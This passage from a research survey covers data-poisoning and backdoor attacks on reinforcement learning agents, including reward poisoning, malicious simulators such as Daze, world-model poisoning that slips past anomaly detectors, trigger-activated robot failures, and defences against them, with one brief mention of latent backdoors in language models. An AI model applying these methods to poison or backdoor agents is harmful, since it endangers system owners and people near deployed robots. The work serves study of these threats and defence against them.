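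A least-squares robot will prefer the road only if feature × reported reward, summed over all its trips, is negative. Each genuine road trip adds 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to this sum, while changing a reward by 1 can subtract at most 0.8. To keep the robot on the road for 10,000 trips, the attacker must change the rewards by more than 10,000 × 0.25 / 0.8 = 3,125 in total. The corresponding attack on a robot that learned each route's value separately required a total change of at most 400. If reported rewards cannot be negative, the attack on the least-squares robot cannot succeed.

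Now suppose the routes have a second feature, with a value of 0 for the road and 0.6 for the bridge. Its true weight is 0, so the true rewards are the same as before. But the attacker can now make this weight appear to be −2/3, which lowers the bridge's apparent reward to 0.4 and leaves the road's at 0.5. The attacker only needs to tamper when the robot crosses the bridge, and crossings become rare as the robot learns.

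The one-feature robot is protected by its built-in assumption that the bridge is worth 1.6 times as much as the road. If the bridge were open on only 30% of days, the robot would still choose it every day, even without an attacker.

### A test for linear tasks

Wang, Xu and Wang (2021), in *When Are Linear Stochastic Bandits Attackable?*, worked out exactly when shared features block an attack in tasks with a single repeated choice. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues extended the result to linear MDPs with H steps. Their test is a convex quadratic program, a type of problem that standard solvers handle well. The program looks for false reward weights θ†ₕ, one set for each step h, that make the gap ε as large as possible, subject to three constraints:

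1. Q†(s, π†(s)) ≥ Q†(s, a) + ε
2. φ(s, π†(s)) · θ†ₕ = φ(s, π†(s)) · θₕ
3. ‖θ†ₕ‖ ≤ √d

Constraints 1 and 2 apply in every state that the target policy π† can reach. In those states, constraint 1 applies to every action a except the target action. Q† is the value of an action under the false rewards and true transitions.

Constraint 1 makes the target action better than every alternative by at least ε. Constraint 2 keeps the target actions' rewards at their true values, so the attacker alters rewards only when the agent takes another action. Constraint 3 limits the size of the weights, so the attacker cannot use arbitrarily large false rewards.

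By the theorem, the task is attackable if and only if the largest achievable gap, ε*, is positive. "Attackable" means that for every no-regret learner, some attack of sublinear cost makes the learner follow the target policy in all but a sublinear number of episodes. For the one-feature robot, constraint 2 fixes the weight at 1, so ε* = 0.5 − 0.8 = −0.3 and the task is not attackable. With two features, constraint 3 lets the second weight fall to −1, which makes the bridge's reward appear to be 0.2. Then ε* = 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3, so the task is attackable.

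If ε* is positive, the attacker reports the false rewards whenever the agent deviates. A no-regret learner deviates only a sublinear number of times, by the same reasoning as in the earlier bound. Each deviation requires a bounded amount of corruption, so the total corruption is also sublinear.

When ε* is negative, LSVI-UCB provably resists every attack of sublinear cost. Suppose such an attack succeeded. The agent would take the target actions so often that the tampering averaged out, and its estimates for them would approach the true values. It would have very little data on the other actions, so they would get larger exploration bonuses. The agent would still choose the target action only if that action's estimated value were at least as high as the others', apart from an error that shrinks to zero. The agent's estimates would then supply weights that satisfy all three constraints with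 a gap of at least zero, which contradicts a negative ε*. The proof uses a slightly modified LSVI-UCB that keeps its weights small and has regret that grows as T^(3/4) instead of √T.

If the gap is exactly zero, the attacker can at best produce a tie. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues count this case as robust because they define a successful attack as one that makes the target action strictly better. Their argument here is weaker than the one for negative gaps because it covers only attacks that the program can represent.

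The program also accounts for Rangi and colleagues' example. If the false rewards must stay between 0 and 1, ε* is 0.5 − 0.6 = −0.1. Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues claim a similar link to Zhang and colleagues' upper threshold, with a cap of Δ on each change in place of constraint 3. They give the gap as 2/(1 + γ) times the amount by which Δ exceeds the threshold. That formula is inconsistent with constraint 2. With a cap of 0.2 in the original two-route example, it gives a gap of 0.1, which the attacker can reach only by raising the road's reward to 0.7. If the road's reward stays at 0.5, the bridge's can fall only to 0.6, and the gap is −0.1.

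Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues call a task that fails the test "intrinsically robust", but the protection also depends on the learner. The theorem guarantees only that some no-regret learner resists the attack. If the one-feature robot ignored the shared feature and averaged each route's rewards separately, the attacker could fool it with as little tampering as before.

The protection also applies to only one target policy at a time. In an example from Wang and colleagues, a learner chooses among three options with features (0, 1), (1, 2) and (−1, 2). The true weights are (1, 1), so the rewards are 1, 3 and 1. An attacker who wants the learner to choose the first option has to keep the second weight at 1. The other two rewards then add up to 4, so at least one of them is higher than the target's. But the attacker can get the learner to choose the third option with false weights of (−1,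 0), which leave its reward at 1 and make the other two appear to be 0 and −1. Either choice gives the learner 2 less per round than the best option, so an attacker who only wants to do damage can switch to the third option.

The theorem assumes a white-box attacker, who knows the features, rewards and transitions. An attacker who knows less can do no better, so a task classed as robust is also robust against them, but they may be unable to find the right false rewards for a task classed as attackable. The theorem also covers only changes to rewards. In Rangi and colleagues' example, ε* is negative, yet the attacker succeeds by replacing actions as well as changing rewards.

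### Experiments on learned representations

Few realistic tasks are linear in any obvious set of features, so Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues used CTRL, which trains neural networks to find features that make a task approximately linear. They applied it to a simulated running robot (Half-Cheetah), a car that must climb a hill (Mountain-Car), a pendulum, and a small grid game (FrozenLake). The attacker tried to make the robot run backwards, the car climb the opposite hill, the pendulum stay at 90 degrees, and the FrozenLake agent miss its goal.

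CTRL's training is random, so each run produced a different representation. For each task, the researchers collected 100 representations that the test classed as attackable and 100 classed as robust, then attacked each for up to 20,000 episodes. They checked whether the attacker's total change levelled off relative to a straight line fitted to the start of the attack, and whether the agent adopted the target behaviour. The table gives the share of cases where the outcome matched the test's prediction.

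| Task | Attackable: cost levelled off | Attackable: target behaviour learned | Robust: cost did not level off | Robust: target behaviour not learned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake | 100% | 98% | 100% | 93% |
| Half-Cheetah | 100% | 100% | 94% | 91% |
| Mountain-Car | 100% | 98% | 92% | 88% |
| Pendulum | 100% | 97% | 95% | 93% |

The test predicted most outcomes correctly, but the agent still learned the target behaviour in 7% to 12% of the cases classed as robust. The FrozenLake result for attackable cases is weak evidence, because an agent that had learned nothing would also fail to reach the goal.

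These results apply to the learned representations, and Aguilar Escamilla and colleagues caution that any guarantees may not carry over to the original nonlinear task. Half-Cheetah yielded representations of both kinds, so analyzing one of them does not establish whether the underlying task is safe.

The researchers also tested how errors in the model affect the verdict, using artificial linear MDPs with 20 states, five actions and ten features. When they added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.2 to the reward weights, the verdict stayed the same in at least 98% of tasks where ε* was above 0.1 or below −0.1, but in only 60% of those closer to zero. Noise in the transitions never reversed the verdict. Noise in the features, which CTRL has to estimate, often reversed it even at low levels.

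## Attacks by someone who does not know the environment

Most of the attacks described so far assume that the attacker knows the true rewards and transitions, but real attackers often know neither. A seller who posts fake purchases to push a product up a shop's rankings seldom knows how the market will respond or which ranking algorithm the shop uses. Rakhsha, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Reward Poisoning in Reinforcement Learning*, use this example to suggest that earlier work may overstate the threat. They also prove that, given enough victims, an attacker who starts with no knowledge of the rewards or transitions can do almost as well as one who knows them.

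### Exploring through the victim

Their attack, U2, targets a series of learners that take turns at the same task, such as a fleet of delivery robots trained one after another. The attacker sees every state, action and true reward, and changes only the reward that the learner receives. It needs to know the possible states and actions, the discount factor, where episodes start and how noisy the rewards are. It tries to minimise the average per step of

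| true reward − altered reward | + λ · [1 if the learner does not take the target action, otherwise 0]

where λ sets the penalty for a deviation.

The attacker uses the first few learners to explore, replacing every reward they receive with 0 or 1 at equal probability while recording the true rewards and transitions. All actions are then equally good, but a learner can only find this out by trying them. A learner that neglected one action would also neglect it in a task where that action was slightly better. The guaranteed number of tries per action grows as 1/α², where α is the error in the learner's final policy, so halving α quadruples the guaranteed exploration.

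Once the attacker has enough data, it works out which MDPs are consistent with that data. It then cuts the reward of each non-target action until the target policy wins by the margin in all of those MDPs. Suppose the attacker knows that the road's value is 0.5, and 100 crossings show that the bridge's value is between 0.7 and 0.9. Under U2, the attacker has to allow for a value of 0.9, so with a margin of 0.1 it cuts the bridge's reward by 0.5. An attacker who knew the true value, 0.8, would need to cut it by only 0.4. After 400 crossings the range is half as wide, and the U2 cut falls to 0.45.

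The attacker makes a large total change during exploration because it tampers with every step. In the two-route example, a coin flip changes the reward by 0.5 on average whichever route the robot takes, so the changes add up to 500 over 1,000 exploratory trips. The informed attacker in the earlier example needed a total change of at most 400 for 10,000 trips. But the number of learners needed for exploration grows only as the logarithm of the fleet size, so in a large enough fleet the change made during exploration becomes negligible per robot.

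*Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* objects that it is hard to decide when to stop exploring. U2 has an explicit but very cautious rule for this. In a task with 10 states, two actions, rewards that span a range of 1, γ = 0.9 and 1,000 learners, an attacker might accept cuts up to 0.1 larger than necessary and a 5% chance that its data are misleading. The rule would then make it explore until it had seen each action in each state about 1.9 billion times. The evidence for U2 is a theorem, not an experiment, and the attack would probably be impractical as it stands because it needs so much exploration. An attacker who has already watched many other learners could skip the exploration. *Provably Efficient Black-Box Action Poisoning Attacks Against Reinforcement Learning* (2021) shows that an attacker who replaces actions instead of rewards can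 also work from observed states, actions and rewards alone.

### Poisoning deep policy learners

U2 counts visits to every state, which is unworkable when a state is a long list of joint angles and speeds. Sun, Huo and Huang (2020) had already designed an attack for such tasks in *Vulnerability-Aware Poisoning Mechanism for Online RL with Unknown Dynamics*. The attack targets policy-gradient learners, which store the policy as a neural network. In each round, the learner collects a batch of experience, adjusts the network to make the more rewarding actions more likely, and discards the batch.

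The attacker intercepts batches of recorded states, actions and rewards and can alter them before the learner uses them, but cannot act in the environment. It can alter only a limited number of batches, and each only by a limited amount. Since later batches do not exist yet, it considers only the learner's next policy, and tries either to lower that policy's reward or to move the policy closer to a target policy. It predicts the next policy by running the learner's algorithm on both the clean batch and the altered one. It estimates state values from the clean data because poisoning makes the learner's own estimates unreliable.

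Some batches are more vulnerable than others. Sun and colleagues define the stability radius of an update as the smallest change to the batch that would shift the resulting policy by more than a set amount in some state. In practice, the attacker checks how far its best permitted change would shift the policy, and alters the batch only if that shift is large compared with the shifts for earlier batches.

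The experiments covered four learning algorithms and five simulated tasks, from balancing a pole to making a robot run, with 10 runs per setting. The attack reduced the learners' rewards more than random changes did, and attacking vulnerable batches worked better than attacking random ones in almost every case. Random changes sometimes helped the learner. An action with a low immediate reward can lead to much better states later, so an attacker who considers only immediate rewards may push the agent towards a better policy.

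On two of the tasks, agents also learned to keep moving right under the attack. An older method, which distorts each state until the agent favours the target action, mostly failed against these learners. They sample actions from the policy's probabilities, so an agent that gives the target action a probability of 0.51 still does something else 49% of the time.

In the main experiments, the attacker can copy the learner's network. Without that access, the attacker trains an imitation of the network on the same batches the learner receives. This attack was weaker but still reduced the learner's reward. The attacker still needs to know which algorithm the learner uses.

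### Treating the victim's learning as a control problem

An outsider may be unable to change the rewards, for example if a robot's own sensors generate them. *Transferable Environment Poisoning* (Xu, Wang and colleagues, 2021) therefore studies an attacker who can alter only the robot's surroundings. In the paper's main test, the attacker changes the heights of cells in a hilly grid world, where the chance that a move succeeds depends on the difference in height between the two cells.

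This attacker is itself a reinforcement learning agent, and the victim's learning process is its environment. The attacker's state is the victim's current policy and the changes made to the terrain so far, and its action is a further change. The victim then trains for a while on the new terrain, and the policy it learns becomes part of the attacker's next state. The attacker can therefore plan a series of changes and adjust them to the victim's progress.

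The cost compares what the victim does on the altered terrain with what the attacker would ideally like, which is the target policy on the original terrain:

Cost = Σ μ(s) π(a | s) · KL( P̂(s′ | s, a) π(a′ | s′) ‖ P(s′ | s, a) π†(a′ | s′) )

The sum runs over states and actions, π is the victim's policy, and μ(s) is again the share of time spent in state s. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. Here it separates into penalties for altering the transitions and for each departure from the target policy.

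In the two-route example, lowering the probability that the bridge is open from 0.8 to 0.4 gives a divergence of 0.4 ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 ln(0.6/0.2) ≈ 0.38. The formula multiplies this by the share of trips on which the robot crosses the bridge. Once the robot always takes the road, the formula gives zero for the attack, even if the attacker keeps the bridge in bad condition.

In the hilly grid world, the terrain attack got the victim to take the desired action in 95% of the states the attacker cared about. Two versions of Zhang and colleagues' adaptive reward attack reached 85% and 40%. The version that reached 85% also froze the victim's value estimates wherever the victim had learned the desired action, which requires control over the learner itself. On a second grid, with two possible goals, the terrain attack reached 94%.

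Xu and colleagues also trained the attacker on one learning algorithm and used it against others. They practised on Q-learning and two other simple algorithms in turn, and each time the attack's success rate on the other learners passed 80% within 3,000 steps. They argue that the environment determines which policy is best, while the algorithm affects only how quickly the learner finds it. Practising on Q-learning gave the best results, perhaps because it explores more. In a harder test, the attacker had to infer the victim's policy from its moves. It reached the same final success rate, but more slowly, and it still had to know the environment's dynamics.

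The 2022 attack by Xu and colleagues removed that requirement. One neural network compresses the victim's recorded states and actions into a list of numbers, z. Two others learn to predict the victim's actions and the environment's next states from it, so z has to carry information about both. The attacker computes the same kind of list, z†, for the behaviour it wants, and minimises

Cost = (1 − ω) · [1 − cos(z, z†)] + ω · (change in settings / largest possible change)

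where cos(z, z†) is 1 if the two lists point in the same direction. The second term is needed because the first misses any change to the environment that does not affect the victim's behaviour. In the grid world, raising ω from 0 to 0.5 reduced the total change to the terrain by a quarter. But the attacker took longer to train, at about 800 episodes with ω = 0.5 compared with 300 with ω = 0.1.

This attack did about as well on the hilly grid as the version that knew the dynamics. Xu and colleagues then tried it on a simulated lunar lander, where the attacker could change the wind every 80 training episodes. The craft was supposed to land between two flags, but the attacker wanted it to hover near the right-hand one for at least 1,000 steps. A deep version of Q-learning adopted the attacker's target behaviour almost exactly after two changes, and PPO, a widely used policy-gradient method,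 reached a similarity of over 90% after three. A simpler policy-gradient learner needed ten. The similarity score comes from the attacker's own network, so it is weaker evidence than a count of successful hovers.

An attacker who doesn't know the dynamics still needs a great deal of access. The attacker here learns its strategy by repeatedly restarting a practice victim and watching it train under different conditions, which took 23 hours of computing for the grid world. To mislead a single delivery robot, an attacker would need a good simulator or a similar robot to practise on.

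### Altering rewards and next states together

The 2024 method in *Online Poisoning Attack Against Reinforcement Learning under Black-box Environments* needs no practice victim. The attacker sits between the environment and the agent and can falsify both the reward and the next state in each record. It does not know the transition probabilities, but it does know which next states are possible after each action. With probability δ, which it sets separately for each state and action, it replaces the true next state with one drawn at random from the n possible ones. The agent therefore sees the transition probabilities

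P̂(s′ | s, a) = (1 − δ) P(s′ | s, a) + δ / n

This limits what the attacker can do by changing transitions alone. A crossing has two possible outcomes, so even with δ = 1 the bridge appears to be open half the time. To make the bridge appear worth 0.4, the attacker must also cut its average reward by 0.1.

The attacker minimizes the squares of the reward changes and of δ while keeping the target action better than every other action by the margin in every state. It improves its estimates using the records it handles, adding a penalty wherever the target action falls short. To enforce the Bellman equation, the method treats the poisoned rewards as the solution of a separate inner problem. It doesn't use a similar penalty here because estimating the penalty's effect without bias takes two independent next states for the same state and action, and the attacker sees only one.

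The method was tested only on a Q-learning agent in a small maze. Over five runs, the agent learned to move down instead of right from the first square, with the intended margin of 1.0, which took it through squares with a penalty of −5. The set-up helped the attacker because the environment produced a record for every state and action in every round. There is no proof yet that the method converges in general.

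### World models as a target

These older attacks worked on small mazes and fairly simple simulated tasks. More recent work deals with agents that learn a world model, a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and a possible action. The agent uses it to compare plans before acting. The main victim in *Stealthy World Model Manipulation via Data Poisoning* (Hu, Sun and Zheng, 2026) is TD-MPC2, an agent that considers 512 action sequences, predicts their results three steps ahead, carries out the first action of the best one and then plans again.

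Developers may train a world model on a large general dataset and later update it with records from a robot in use. Hu and colleagues study an attacker with access to the second dataset. In their main experiments, the model had trained on a million clean transitions and the update used 5,000 more. The attacker could change the recorded next state in up to 500 of these, but not the starting states, actions or rewards. The attacker does not know the environment's equations but can collect data from a clean copy of it. It knows the victim's network and training method, which makes the main results a worst case.

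The attacker cannot simply pick a bad policy and teach it, because there may be no plausible world model in which that policy looks best. The attack, called SWAAP, instead starts by looking for a model that is both harmful and plausible:

minimise [ real reward from planning with the model ] + λ · [ the model's prediction error ]

A larger λ keeps the model closer to the truth. The search concentrates on errors that change decisions. If two routes were worth 0.50 and 0.51, an error of just over 0.01 could reverse the choice, whereas the delivery robot's model would have to be wrong by more than 0.3.

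To find such errors, the attacker needs to know how a small change in the model affects the value of a plan. Hu and colleagues derive a formula for this. It resembles the one used in policy-gradient learning, but it calculates how the expected reward changes as particular next states, rather than particular actions, become more likely.

In the second stage, the attacker searches for changes to the recorded next states that will make ordinary training move the victim's model roughly towards this harmful model. This is possible because the direction of each training step depends on the data. The attacker also limits how unusual the altered records look.

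Hu and colleagues tested SWAAP on 12 simulated robot tasks. They compared it with random changes to the same number of records and with installing the harmful model directly, which a data attacker cannot do. The table gives the average total reward on six of the tasks.

| Task | No attack | Random changes | SWAAP | Harmful model installed directly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanoid, walking | 868 | 826 | 775 | 307 |
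| Dog, running | 637 | 607 | 478 | 270 |
| Cheetah, running | 838 | 830 | 806 | 389 |
| Hand, twirling a pen | 3,574 | 3,024 | 2,771 | 2,743 |
| Robot arm, pushing | 1,784 | 1,476 | 1,641 | 1,464 |
| Robot arm, football | 1,724 | 1,711 | 1,479 | 1,555 |

Across all 12 tasks, SWAAP reduced the reward by between 4% and 25%, with a median of 11%. The median reduction was 5% for random changes and 36% for the directly installed model. On two tasks, random changes did more damage than SWAAP. These settings favoured concealment, and the attack could do much more harm when concealment was given less priority. In one such test on the walking humanoid, the reward fell from 866 to 521 with 10% of the records altered and to 242 with 30%, although results varied widely between episodes. Adding clean data reduced the harm, and the reward was 679 when the same 500 altered records were part of a dataset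 of 25,000 instead of 5,000.

### How well the detectors worked

Hu and colleagues tried several standard defences. The simplest compares each new record with the prediction of a trusted clean model. The average discrepancy hardly changed after poisoning, and for the walking humanoid it was 0.090 before and after. The altered records also did not stand out in a plot that reduced the humanoid's states to two dimensions.

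A third detector, CUSUM, adds up unusually large discrepancies along a sequence of records, so that many that are too small to raise an alarm alone can raise one together. On the pushing task, it flagged 40% of the poisoned sequences when little was done to conceal the attack, and 6% of the clean ones. At the main setting, it flagged only 8% of the poisoned sequences, hardly better than chance. The humanoid result was similar, but that test had only 10 poisoned and 10 clean sequences.

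TRIM is a training method that discards the records that fit worst. On the walking humanoid, it lowered the reward from 521 to 183. Hu and colleagues suspect that the poisoned data caused TRIM to discard clean records.

Two other checks look more promising for detection. If the records are stored in order, each next state should match the starting state of the following record, and the basic attack breaks this match. A version of the attack that keeps the records consistent did less damage. The poisoned models also predicted less accurately in use. On the pushing task their error rose from 0.080 to 0.171, which an owner who monitored predictions might notice. But by then the robot may already have acted on bad plans, and the owner would still have to recover the clean dynamics. None of the detectors was designed for this attack, so the results do not show that a specialised one would fail.

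### The gap between the intended and the achieved model

The attack's main weakness is that altered data move the victim's model only part of the way to the harmful model. With 30% of the records altered in a test on the walking humanoid, the distance between the two models fell by about a quarter, from 0.15 to 0.11. Some harmful models are harder to produce with altered data than others, but the first stage doesn't check this when choosing one. Copying the harmful model's predictions straight into the dataset did less damage than SWAAP's second stage, leaving the humanoid with a reward of 727 instead of 521.

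Hu and colleagues also ran a preliminary test with a less informed attacker, which prepared its data using a model trained only on the football task. The victim used a different model trained on many tasks. Its average reward fell from 1,380 to 1,115 on football and from 1,290 to 1,064 on pushing, but the spread between episodes was larger than either drop. On another type of world model, which plans from camera images, poisoning 15% of the data cut the success rate at pushing an object into place from 92% to 77%. The intended model would have cut it to 72%, so this attack achieved three-quarters of the planned damage.

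## Malicious simulators and backdoors

An agent that always follows the attacker's policy can reveal the attack. For example, if the delivery robot never takes the bridge, its owner may notice that it earns less than it should. A backdoor is harder to notice, because the agent behaves normally until a chosen signal, the trigger, appears. The trigger might be a patch of pixels, an object in front of a camera or a series of moves by an opponent. Ordinary performance tests don't include the trigger, so the agent passes them.

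The attacker therefore has two aims. Rathbun, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Beware Untrusted Simulators*, express them as two quantities to minimise, both averaged over the states s of the clean task:

Failure under the trigger = 1 − π⁺(a⁺ | δ(s))

Change without the trigger = | V(π⁺, s) − V(π, s) |

Here a⁺ is the action the attacker wants, δ(s) is state s with the trigger added, and π⁺ is the poisoned agent's policy. The same algorithm learns policy π without an attack, and V is a policy's value in the clean task. For continuous actions such as wheel speeds, failure is the distance between the agent's action and a⁺. The two aims need not conflict, because triggered states do not occur in the clean task and the agent can learn a separate behaviour for them.

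### Backdoors that alter rewards

*TrojDRL* (Kiourti, Wardega et al., 2019) presented the first backdoor attack on deep reinforcement learning agents. The attacker adds a small patch to a few game screens during training, then sets the reward to +1 if the agent takes the target action and −1 if it does not. Altering 20,000 of 80 million training states, or 0.025%, could be enough to implant the backdoor. In the strong version, the attacker runs the training and can also replace the agent's actions. In the weak version, the attacker changes only states and rewards, which the supplier of an environment could do.

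*SleeperNets* (Rathbun, Amato and Oprea, 2024) proves that fixed rewards like these fail if the target action has bad enough consequences. In the paper's own attack, the attacker waits until an episode is over, then sets the reward in each triggered state to cancel the estimated value of whatever came next, leaving only a bonus for the target action to distinguish one action from another. This attacker needs access to the training records on the victim's machine.

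The altered rewards can be easy to detect. In the Atari game Q\*bert, where rewards normally lie between 0 and 1, TrojDRL and SleeperNets produced rewards as low as −5 and as high as 6. Rathbun, Oprea and Amato (2024), in *Adversarial Inception Backdoor Attacks against Reinforcement Learning*, point out that a simple range check would catch them. When the researchers restricted the attacks' rewards to the normal range, with the trigger in 0.3% of training steps, SleeperNets induced the target action 56% of the time on Q\*bert and never on Frogger.

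The same paper introduces Q-Incept, which stays within the range by also falsifying the agent's recorded actions. Suppose one action leads to a reward of 1 on every later step, while the target action ends the episode. With γ = 0.99, the good action is worth 99, so a bonus of 1 cannot make the target action look better. Q-Incept picks a step where the agent chose the good action, adds the trigger and relabels the action as the target. The target then seems to be worth 99 plus the bonus. Q-Incept succeeded every time on both games, but its attacker needs the same access to training records as in SleeperNets and must also alter the recorded actions.

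### A backdoor in the dynamics alone

Engineers often train robots in simulators that other people wrote. Many of these simulators, including the widely used MuJoCo and PyBullet, take in an action and return the next state, while the user's code computes the reward. A malicious developer of such a simulator cannot see or change the rewards and does not know the user's task. Rathbun and colleagues designed an attack called Daze for this situation.

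The simulator occasionally adds the trigger to a state. If the agent responds with the target action, the simulator removes the trigger and the agent continues from the same state. If it responds with any other action, the simulator replaces its chosen actions with random ones for a while. The simulated physics stays correct throughout. Random actions usually turn out badly, so the agent tends to receive less reward from the user's own reward function when it ignores the trigger.

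Suppose the delivery robot trains in a simulator like this, where the trigger is a blue lamp at the fork and the target action is taking the road. If the robot chooses the bridge while the lamp is lit, the simulator picks a route at random, which is worth 0.65. If it chooses the road, the lamp goes out and the robot may choose again, so it can take the bridge and expect 0.8. It therefore learns to choose the road whenever the lamp is lit. Outside the simulator, it gets no second choice, so it gets 0.5 on any day when someone lights a blue lamp at the fork. On all other days it takes the bridge, as it should.

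This training does not depend on how harmful the target action actually is. If the target were a third option, driving into the river for a reward of 0, a random choice would be worth about 0.43 and compliance would still lead to 0.8. Ordinary reward poisoning needs a larger false reward to induce a more harmful action, whereas the incentive to comply under Daze depends only on how much the agent loses by acting at random.

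The attack's guarantee rests on an assumption about that loss. Rathbun and colleagues call a policy reasonable if, in every state,

V(s) > average of Q(s, a) over all actions a

where Q(s, a) is the action's value under that policy. In other words, the policy does better than choosing its next action at random. They assume that for every policy that is not reasonable, some reasonable policy is better in every state, so random action is never optimal. Under this assumption, they prove that any policy that is optimal in the malicious simulator has two properties:

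1. It takes the target action in every triggered state.
2. It is optimal in the clean task.

A learner that solves the malicious simulator perfectly therefore achieves both of the attacker's aims. The theorems do not cover how close a real learner will get to a perfect solution, or how long it will take.

The assumption is stronger than the attack needs in practice. If the road and the bridge were equally good, a random choice at the fork would not harm the robot. But if the robot then had to steer through traffic, losing control for longer would still harm it. Rathbun and colleagues argue that the results should hold as long as the agent has some chance of reaching a state where random actions are harmful.

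### How well Daze worked

The tests covered three simulated robots from MuJoCo, two custom robot tasks and four Atari games. The trigger appeared in 1% of training steps for the robots and 0.3% for the games. The table shows how often each attack induced the target action when the trigger was present, and the agent's average return without the trigger. A robot's action counted as a success if every component was within 0.2 of the target.

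| Task | Daze | TrojDRL | SleeperNets | Return after Daze | Return with no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Half-Cheetah | 92.4% | 20.3% | 3.3% | 1,628 | 1,736 |
| Hopper | 94.1% | 25.6% | 7.5% | 2,322 | 2,085 |
| Reacher | 98.5% | 65.5% | 0.0% | −5.1 | −5.4 |
| Intersection | 92.3% | 65.5% | 99.8% | 227 | 238 |
| Waiter | 93.2% | 5.4% | 74.5% | 393 | 441 |
| Q\*bert | 99.3% | 88.2% | 100% | 18,052 | 17,322 |
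| Frogger | 99.9% | 95.7% | 100% | 480 | 380 |
| Pacman | 99.4% | 98.6% | 100% | 592 | 629 |
| Breakout | 97.6% | 98.5% | 100% | 466 | 477 |

Daze had no access to rewards but nearly matched SleeperNets on the games. Its large lead on the MuJoCo robots is less informative, because TrojDRL and SleeperNets were built for tasks with a short list of actions and Rathbun and colleagues had to adapt them. The MuJoCo tests also used an artificial trigger, an extra number appended to the robot's state, whereas the custom tasks used a visible object.

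The poisoning rates leave out the steps on which the agent had lost control. These steps made up another 0.1% to 0.2% of training on the games and 0.2% to 2.3% on the robot tasks. Returns without the trigger stayed close to normal, although they fell 6% on Half-Cheetah and 11% on Waiter.

In further tests on Hopper, the length of the punishment mattered more than the frequency of the trigger. With the trigger in 1% of steps, making the punishment sixteen times longer raised the success rate from 40% to 96%. Showing the trigger more often gave no consistent benefit. Combining the longest punishment with a trigger rate of 2% reduced the normal return to 1,408, which an owner might well notice.

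Rathbun and colleagues then ran the trained policies for the two custom tasks on physical robots. They believe this is the first demonstration of a reinforcement learning backdoor on real hardware. In Intersection, a small wheeled robot has to wait for another robot before it crosses. In Waiter, a larger robot carries a ball on a plate to a table. The trigger was a plus-shaped piece of foam hung in view of the robot's depth camera. Both robots did their tasks correctly without the trigger, but when it was present, the Intersection robot accelerated into the other robot, and the Waiter robot turned sharply left, crashed and dropped the ball.

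The evidence from the physical robots consists of videos and recorded speeds, so the success rates in the table apply only to the simulated robots. The researchers also built the real rooms to closely resemble the simulated ones. The demonstration shows that a backdoor can still work after the move to hardware, but not how often it would in a less controlled setting.

### A backdoor from a training partner

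An attacker may not need to control the environment. Developers who train agents for games and other competitive tasks often download opponents for them to practise against. *Fox in the Henhouse* (Liu, Cullen et al., 2025) introduces a malicious opponent that sees only what any opponent would see and makes only legal moves.

The malicious opponent usually plays to win. Occasionally it makes a fixed series of trigger moves, such as standing still for four steps. If the victim responds with the actions the attacker wants, the opponent starts losing on purpose. The victim's rewards are genuine because it really is winning, so it learns that this response leads to reward. Later, any opponent who knows the trigger can use it to make the victim play badly.

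With a 3% chance of starting the trigger during training, the attack's success rate peaked at 91.3%, in a boxing game. In that case, the victim's average return fell from 82.6 to 13.1 when the trigger moves took up 30% of the opponent's time. Across 12 combinations of game, learning algorithm and network, the median success rate was about 51%, with a range of 31% to 91%. Networks with a longer memory were more vulnerable in every comparison, probably because the reward for compliance arrives some time after the trigger.

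Liu and colleagues report that training looked normal under the attack, but one Pong agent's return against an ordinary opponent fell from 18.9 to 15.3.

### What a buyer of a simulator could check

Checking the rewards does not reveal Daze, and a good score in the clean task does not rule it out, because the attack is designed to produce one. Rathbun and colleagues advise buyers to use open-source or in-house simulators and inspect the code. This is sensible, but they do not report how often a reviewer would find the attack. Simulators often add noise to observations and actions to prepare agents for the real world, and a developer could disguise Daze as part of this noise.

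A buyer with a second, trusted simulator could run the same actions from the same states in both and compare the results. Because Daze's physics is correct, the buyer would have to check whether each movement follows from the action the agent chose, not just whether the movement is possible. There would be many mismatches to find, since the agent in the Half-Cheetah tests lacked control for about 40,000 of 2 million training steps. But deliberate noise also breaks the link between action and movement. To distinguish an attack from noise, the buyer would look for a loss of control that follows one particular feature of the scene and that only one action prevents. Rathbun and colleagues expect that finding such patterns without many false alarms will take new methods.

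Other checks examine the trained agent. *PolicyGuard* (Guo and Huang, 2026) records an agent's normal behaviour and flags any step that looks unfamiliar. Against Q-Incept, it caught 75% of triggered steps in Pong and 80% in Breakout, but it also flagged about 10% of normal steps, or about 20 false alarms in a 200-step episode.

Yu, Yin and colleagues (2026), in *BehaviorGuard*, monitor the probabilities an agent assigns to its actions. If these stay unusual for several steps, their system sometimes substitutes a typical action. On Breakout, this raised the return of an agent backdoored with TrojDRL from 33 to 518 when the trigger was present. The same agent scored 445 without the trigger or the defence. They have not yet tested the system against an attacker who tries to keep the probabilities normal.

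Both methods need a record of the agent's behaviour in a clean environment, for which Guo and Huang used 20,000 episodes. A buyer who has only the malicious simulator cannot produce this record. A record made in that simulator would include the agent's responses to the trigger as part of its normal behaviour.

A buyer could also search for the trigger before deployment. *Plan2Cleanse* (Chen, Chin and colleagues, 2026) uses a planning algorithm to look for opponent moves that make the agent lose reward. It found the trigger more than 99% of the time in a contest between simulated humanoids. The method needs a simulator but no clean data. It would probably fail in the Daze simulator, because the agent loses no reward there by complying with the trigger. In a clean simulator, the search would still have to include objects like the foam plus sign.

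Another defence is meant to remove the trigger from the agent's observations by filtering out anything unusual compared with clean data. When Rathbun and colleagues tested it against Q-Incept, the attack's success rate on Q\*bert fell to 18%. They then trained the backdoor to respond to what was left of the trigger after filtering, and no setting of the filter could stop this version of the attack without ruining the agent's normal performance.

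Further training in a trusted environment does not reliably remove a backdoor either. Liu and colleagues trained one victim for another 128,000 steps against ordinary opponents, but the trigger's success rate fell only from 83.2% to 69.5%. For language models, *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors* (2026) describes a case where later, harmless training strengthens an existing backdoor, although the model must have network access during training. A buyer who has a trusted simulator is therefore better off training a new agent in it than trying to repair one from a suspect source.

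## Planning for the worst case over a set of possible dynamics

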